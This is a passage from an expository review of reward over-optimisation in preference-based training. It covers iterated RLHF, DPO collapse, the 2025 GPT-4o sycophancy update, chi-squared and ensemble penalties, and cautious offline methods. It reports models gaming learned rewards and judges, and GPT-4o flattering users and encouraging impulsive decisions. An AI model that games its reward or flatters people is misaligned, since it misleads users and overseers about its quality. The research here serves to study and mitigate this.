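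In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment for four rounds. Their language model had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied 1,000 new comparisons per round. They measured the learned reward and the gold score every 300 training steps, so they could follow the rise and fall within each round. Most results are averages over eight runs.

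In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended below the starting model's. By the fourth round, the gap between learned reward and gold score had narrowed, and the gold score stayed positive even at a high KL divergence. Improvements levelled off after three rounds for most methods, and some over-optimisation remained.

Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. The last round then had four times as much data as the first, so the improvement is not only due to fresher labels. But a version trained on just the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round, so labels on the current model's answers evidently help even without more data.

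These results came from retraining the starting model with the improved reward in each round. Gao and colleagues' calculation instead assumes that each round continues from the previous round's model, which worked badly in this experiment. A model that had over-optimised in the second round did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had become so alike that the new reward had few differences to score. Starting each round partway between the old starting point and the latest model led to steady improvement on average, but not in the runs that had over-optimised most.

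### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It turns round the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that the reward of an answer becomes

penalty strength × log(new probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt.

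The constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the language model's own probabilities. Training then needs no sampled answers, and so no exploration.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. As the models' KL divergence from the reference model grew, their win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. When the penalty on this divergence was weak, performance often peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then declined for the rest of the run. Over-optimisation was worst in the smallest model, while the largest model showed little or none when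 trained with IPO.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. This is a fair summary of the general shape, but the IPO result shows that the size of the decline depends a good deal on both the method and the model size.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that appear in no comparison. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the reverse, and nobody judges the third. The loss is lowest when the model gives the first two equally often, which is true if it gives each half the time but also if it almost always gives the third. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data.

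Li, Javanmardi and colleagues reported a more drastic failure in their October 2026 study, *ECHO*. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model, to rank lists of four driving responses by how serious the consequences would be. The loss compared the responses' average log-probability per token (a word or part of one). The trained model picked the best response in 99.5% of 600 new lists, but when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless fragment "textt" in nearly every sample. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed in this or a similar way within six times the standard amount of training.

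The cause was a shift in the model's internal state that was almost the same for preferred and rejected answers. In four collapsing runs, it lowered the log-probability of both by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3. The loss depends on the gap, so the shift barely affected it, much as the extra sixes cancelled in the corridor. The researchers confirmed the cause by subtracting half of the shift's effect on the output, which reduced the share of broken answers from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

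They also compared 17 Llama-2 runs trained on a public set of general preference data. Runs that ranked new pairs of answers more accurately tended to produce writing that an outside reward model preferred less often to the untrained model's. The rank correlation was −0.78, and −0.79 with a second judge. These methods have no separate reward model, so the accuracy is that of the language model itself. The runs also differed in their losses and settings, so the correlation doesn't describe changes over the course of one run, and the judges were themselves reward models. Still, the result is a strong reason not to use ranking accuracy to decide which model to release.

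Ordinary DPO did not collapse even with three times the standard amount of training. The judge preferred its answers on 68% of prompts after standard training and 66% after the longer training. SimPO, a method that drops the reference model, got worse but did not collapse when it started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The judge preferred its answers on 63% of prompts after standard training and 34% after the longer training.

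### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

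OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User votes can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes rate single answers, so this is learning from human feedback in the broader sense, without paired comparisons. The case shows that people can approve of an answer that does them no good, and that checks based on approval can miss the problem. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the new version on a small group of users, and the results looked good, but its measures for such tests include the same votes. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the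 tests required for release measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model.

The incident doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the votes, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left out one change and compare how often they flattered people. OpenAI reports no such experiment in its account, which it calls an early assessment. It also gives no measurements from during training, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the model first improved and then got worse.

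Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, similarly complain that earlier research often leaves unclear whether the reward or the training algorithm is responsible. They work out when a fixed reward increases agreement with users' false beliefs. Under light optimisation, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards can determine whether agreement increases under strong optimisation.

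Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers. Correcting answers earn a reward of 1. Agreeing answers earn 0, except for one in a hundred that is charming enough to earn 5. With a KL penalty of strength 2, the best policy agrees only 14% of the time, so training appears to have reduced the problem. Weakening the penalty to 0.5 raises that figure to 88%. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, the gap in reward between agreeing and correcting answers predicted which way behaviour would shift. A developer could measure that gap before training on a new reward.

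OpenAI's account also describes its training in 2025, when the company first trained a model to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning with a weighted mixture of reward signals covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written guidelines and whether users liked the answer. Research papers from 2026 still treat rewards learned from preferences, explicit or implicit, as a normal part of training. Li and colleagues add that recent systems often repeat the process on fresh comparisons. The papers describe training only in general terms, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the signals' weights, so these sources don't show how much any current model's training depends on human preferences.

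## Trials of methods that keep the agent near labelled behaviour

Many remedies for a misleading reward keep the agent's behaviour close to that in the labelled comparisons, or reduce its reward for behaviour further away. Language model developers mostly use a KL penalty, which compares how often the trained policy and the reference policy choose each action. *Correlated Proxies* argues for comparing how often the two policies reach each situation instead.

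### Penalising unfamiliar situations

A reward counts as a proxy here if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets a lower true return than the reference policy. The definition covers both hand-written and learned rewards, and a proxy can still be badly wrong for states and actions that the reference policy rarely visits.

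The researchers derive a lower bound on the gain in true return over the reference policy. With each gain measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much the two occupancy measures differ:

χ² = average, over the trained policy's visits, of (trained policy's frequency / reference policy's frequency) − 1.

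The proof splits the learned reward into a part proportional to the true reward and an unrelated remainder. A change of policy can raise the remainder's contribution by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), so any learned gain beyond that must come from the true reward. If r is 0.8, for example, a learned gain of 0.5 with a χ² of 0.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. A learned gain of 1 with a χ² of 4 does not guarantee an improvement, because the lower bound on the true gain is then −0.25.

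The agent therefore maximises

learned return − λ × √χ², where λ = standard deviation of the learned reward × √(1 − r²).

In the earlier example of an agent on a line, the learned reward was x and the true reward −|x|. Suppose the reference policy stops at each position from 1 to 5 in 0.1% of runs and divides the other runs equally among the positions from −5 to 0. The correlation is then 0.96, and λ is 0.47. These are the best policies under a χ² penalty and a KL penalty of that strength:

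| Policy | Stops at 0 | Stops at +5 | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 17% | 0.1% | −2.50 |
| Best with KL penalty | 0.3% | 88% | −4.85 |
| Best with χ² penalty | 89% | 3% | −0.38 |

The difference arises because χ² grows much faster than KL for rare behaviour. Always stopping at +5 gives a KL of 6.9 but a χ² of 999. A stronger KL penalty would also have restrained this agent, but the theory provides no formula for its strength. The formula for λ, however, requires an estimate of r, which depends on the unknown true reward.

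Penalties on action choices can also miss small changes that add up. In the insulin simulator, a policy can save money by giving slightly less insulin each time. Its choices stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose gradually leaves the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost no penalty on action choices alone can guarantee a bound like the one above. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot whose whole answer is one action, but they differ when an agent takes many steps.

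In large tasks, the researchers estimate the divergence with a network that learns to tell the two policies' visits apart. It keeps training alongside the agent, unlike the frozen network behind Tien and colleagues' failed penalty. The table gives median true returns over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
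|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Only the chatbot task used a reward learned from preferences, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The other tasks used flawed hand-written rewards. The researchers used the true return to pick the best penalty strength, so the results somewhat overstate how well both penalties work. The table compares finished policies, so it doesn't show whether the unpenalised agents did well before they went wrong.

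The χ² penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task.

### Combining several reward models

Another option is to train several reward models on the same comparisons, called an ensemble, and be wary of behaviour on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the models' scores. They used the average, the lowest score, or a penalised average:

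average of the scores − λ × variance of the scores.

Here are some invented scores from three models for four answers, with λ set to ½:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Penalised average | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and good | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Overrated by one model | 6.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar and better | 5.0, 1.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.67 | 3 |
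| Overrated by all three | 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.99 | 0 |

Given only the top two answers, the average picks the wrong one, while the other two rules pick the familiar answer. Those two rules also rank the familiar answer above the unfamiliar one that is better. All three rules pick the last answer if it is available, although it is the worst of the four.

Coste and colleagues used five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a much larger gold model supplied the labels. In some runs, Coste's team flipped a quarter of these labels to imitate disagreement between people.

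In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the gold score never declined under the lowest-score or penalised-average rule. It did decline under the plain average when the labels were noisy. All three rules achieved a higher final gold score than a single model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline in the gold score but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to these rules prevented the decline with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which made the results considerably worse. The researchers tracked the gold score as optimisation increased, so they could observe its full rise and fall.

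Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time.

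Reward-model ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest models tested, an even larger reward model scored this ensemble's choices above the starting model's summaries 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. In reinforcement learning, weakening the KL penalty could still lower the scores given by the larger reward model while the training objective improved. This happened most with single models and least with the differently pretrained ensembles.

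All members of the ensemble shared some errors. About 8% of the chatbot answers in the comparisons contained lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. During training on the ensemble's average, the share of answers with lists rose to about half. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

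Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data. Their scores then agree, so penalising disagreement has no effect.

### Errors that no disagreement reveals

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. They treat each model's error as the sum of a shared error and an independent error of its own. With J models,

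variance of the average's error = variance of shared error + (variance of own errors / J)

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) × variance of own errors.

If both variances are 1 and there are five models, the average's error has a variance of 1.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. Without the shared error, the variance would be 0.2, but the expected disagreement would still be 0.8.

No analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the models in the ensemble share. If every model scores apologetic answers 2 points too high, the scores are the same as if apologies were worth 2 points more. Telling the two cases apart requires a source outside the ensemble, such as a stronger judge. But a single judge's mistakes look the same as a shared error of the ensemble, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two independent checks, such as an automatic verifier and a separate judge.

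They also bound how much search can exploit the errors. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the highest-scoring of K answers has a score that exceeds its true reward by at most √(2 × error variance × log K) on average, not counting errors that affect all answers to a prompt equally. With the variances above and 1,000 answers, the limit is 5.3 points for one model and 4.1 for five. Adding more models cannot bring it below 3.7.

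*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a policy trained on the average reward from an ensemble of reward models. As the ensemble grows, the policy's true return approaches that of a policy trained on the models' expected reward. If that expected reward is biased, a larger ensemble reproduces the bias more closely instead of removing it.

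A weak KL penalty magnifies the bias exponentially. An answer overrated by 2 points gets about 7 times the weight it should at a penalty strength of 1, and about 55 times at a strength of ½. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments on ensembles.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026), Rentschler and Roberts trained a language model on school mathematics problems. Four models from different families and companies judged whether each answer was correct, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, much as happened with a single judge. The trained model had learned forms of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the answer was wrong.

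The researchers then went back to a single judge and showed it the correct answers to some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly, without collapsing, when it saw 1%. The trial measured the full rise and fall in accuracy against answers that anyone can check. However, the judges' scores did not come from a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

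### Learning from thin data

Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) point out in *Sail into the Headwind* that sparse data can mislead in two ways. An unlucky label can make a poor choice look good, as in Zhu and colleagues' four-action task. It can also make a good choice look bad, so that training degrades a model that was already doing well.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO and several related methods are vulnerable to both overrating poor choices and underrating good ones. Their examples have three choices with rewards between 0 and 1. Overrating a poor choice reduces the reward obtained by more than 0.15, and underrating a good one reduces it by more than 0.1, each with a probability of at least about 10%, regardless of the number of comparisons. Penalties for moving away from the initial model don't prevent either loss, partly because the comparisons may come from other models, so behaviour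 close to the initial model can be far from the data.

To guard against overrating, they choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the comparisons:

maximise over policies, minimise over rewards: comparison loss + η × (policy's average reward − baseline policy's average reward + β × weighted entropy).

The entropy term favours spreading probability over several answers, and η sets how much caution to apply. For the agent on the line, comparisons from the left half fix a − b at 1 but do not determine a + b. The minimisation makes a + b as low as the reward model allows, so the agent loses reward with every step beyond 0.

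This caution does not protect good choices that the data undervalue, so Rashidinejad and Tian also adjust the labels during training. The Bradley–Terry loss changes a prediction in proportion to the gap between the prediction and the label. Moving an untrustworthy label of 0 towards the model's prediction of 0.7 therefore reduces the change and keeps the model closer to its initial behaviour. After training, models using the combined method scored up to 13.0 points higher than those using DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 points higher on Arena-Hard, two tests of chatbot answers.

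Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, trained robots entirely from existing recordings, with labels for only ten pairs of segments per task. Their method fits several reward models and uses each to estimate the long-run value of every action. Where these estimates vary most, it shortens the planning horizon:

discount factor = a lower value, if the variance of the estimates is among the top m% in the batch; the usual value otherwise.

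With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 10 that lies 20 steps ahead is worth 8.2 now. With a factor of 0.8 at every step, it is worth only 0.12, so a large but doubtful distant reward has little influence on what the robot does. Lowering the factor is cautious only if rewards are positive, as they are in this method. In the corridor, where every step away from the dock carries a penalty, a lower factor would give future penalties less weight and make an uncertain route look better.

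The method scored 65.3 on average across ten manipulation tasks, compared with 57.0 for the best alternative. Much of that lead came from its choice of comparisons. In a separate test on seven tasks, a standard method averaged 46. Shortening the horizon with randomly chosen comparisons raised the average to 58, and choosing the comparisons well raised it to 83. Yang and colleagues report only final performance, so it isn't clear whether the shorter horizon prevented a decline or led to better learning throughout.

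### The cost of caution

Suppose the agent on the line should stop at +2, so that the true reward is −|x − 2|. Comparisons between positions from −5 to 0 would have the same results as before. The cautious agent would still stop at 0, with a reward 2 below the maximum, and further comparisons within that range would never reveal the loss.

When an agent stays this close to its data, good performance may also owe little to the learned reward. Yang and colleagues trained some robots with a reward of zero everywhere. On one pushing task these robots scored 57.5, close to the 59.1 scored with the learned reward. On a sweeping task they scored only 29.0, compared with 78.5 with the learned reward. Evidently, robots can do well with a useless reward, but only where the recordings contain enough good behaviour to copy.

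Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, set out to do the opposite and move robots beyond what their initial policies would normally do. In each round, the robot produces a batch of runs and the user picks the best ones. The method has no explicit reward model. It learns one distribution from the preferred runs and another from all successful runs so far, then exaggerates the difference. In an idealised version,

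new probability ∝ current probability × (probability among preferred runs / current probability)^w.

If a high lift makes up 10% of current runs and 25% of preferred ones, copying the preferred runs (w = 1) would raise its share to 25%. With w = 5, the value used in the main experiments, its share would rise to 96%. The formula cannot produce behaviour that currently has no chance of occurring, so progress also depends on the model generalising to slightly higher lifts, which the user can then select in the next round.

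On a physical robot arm, three rounds with 150 labelled runs in total raised the maximum height of a carried cube from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. Other preferences nearly halved the task time or made the robot throw the cube 4.5 times as far. Success rates mostly stayed above 90%. In simulated tasks, a comparison method that only changes how the robot samples from its original policy had little effect on behaviour.

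Larger changes in behaviour made the robot fail its task more often. In simulated tasks with a large pretrained model, about half of the total change came in early rounds, when success rates mostly stayed above 90%. Further change reduced success by 20% to 30%. In another simulated task, the success rate fell to roughly 30%. For someone who wanted both a higher lift and a completed task, the true return could therefore have risen and then fallen, even with fresh labels in every round. The trial did not test whether a robot would overshoot a preferred height, because higher always counted as better.

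The starting policy limited the gains in this trial too. Rho and colleagues trained two initial policies on demonstrations that carried a bowl at an average height of 15 cm. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm for one policy and from 14 to 16 cm for the other. After preference training, the policy with the wider range reached about 24 cm and still succeeded more than 85% of the time. The policy with the narrower range reached only about 20 cm, and its success rate dropped to roughly 50%.
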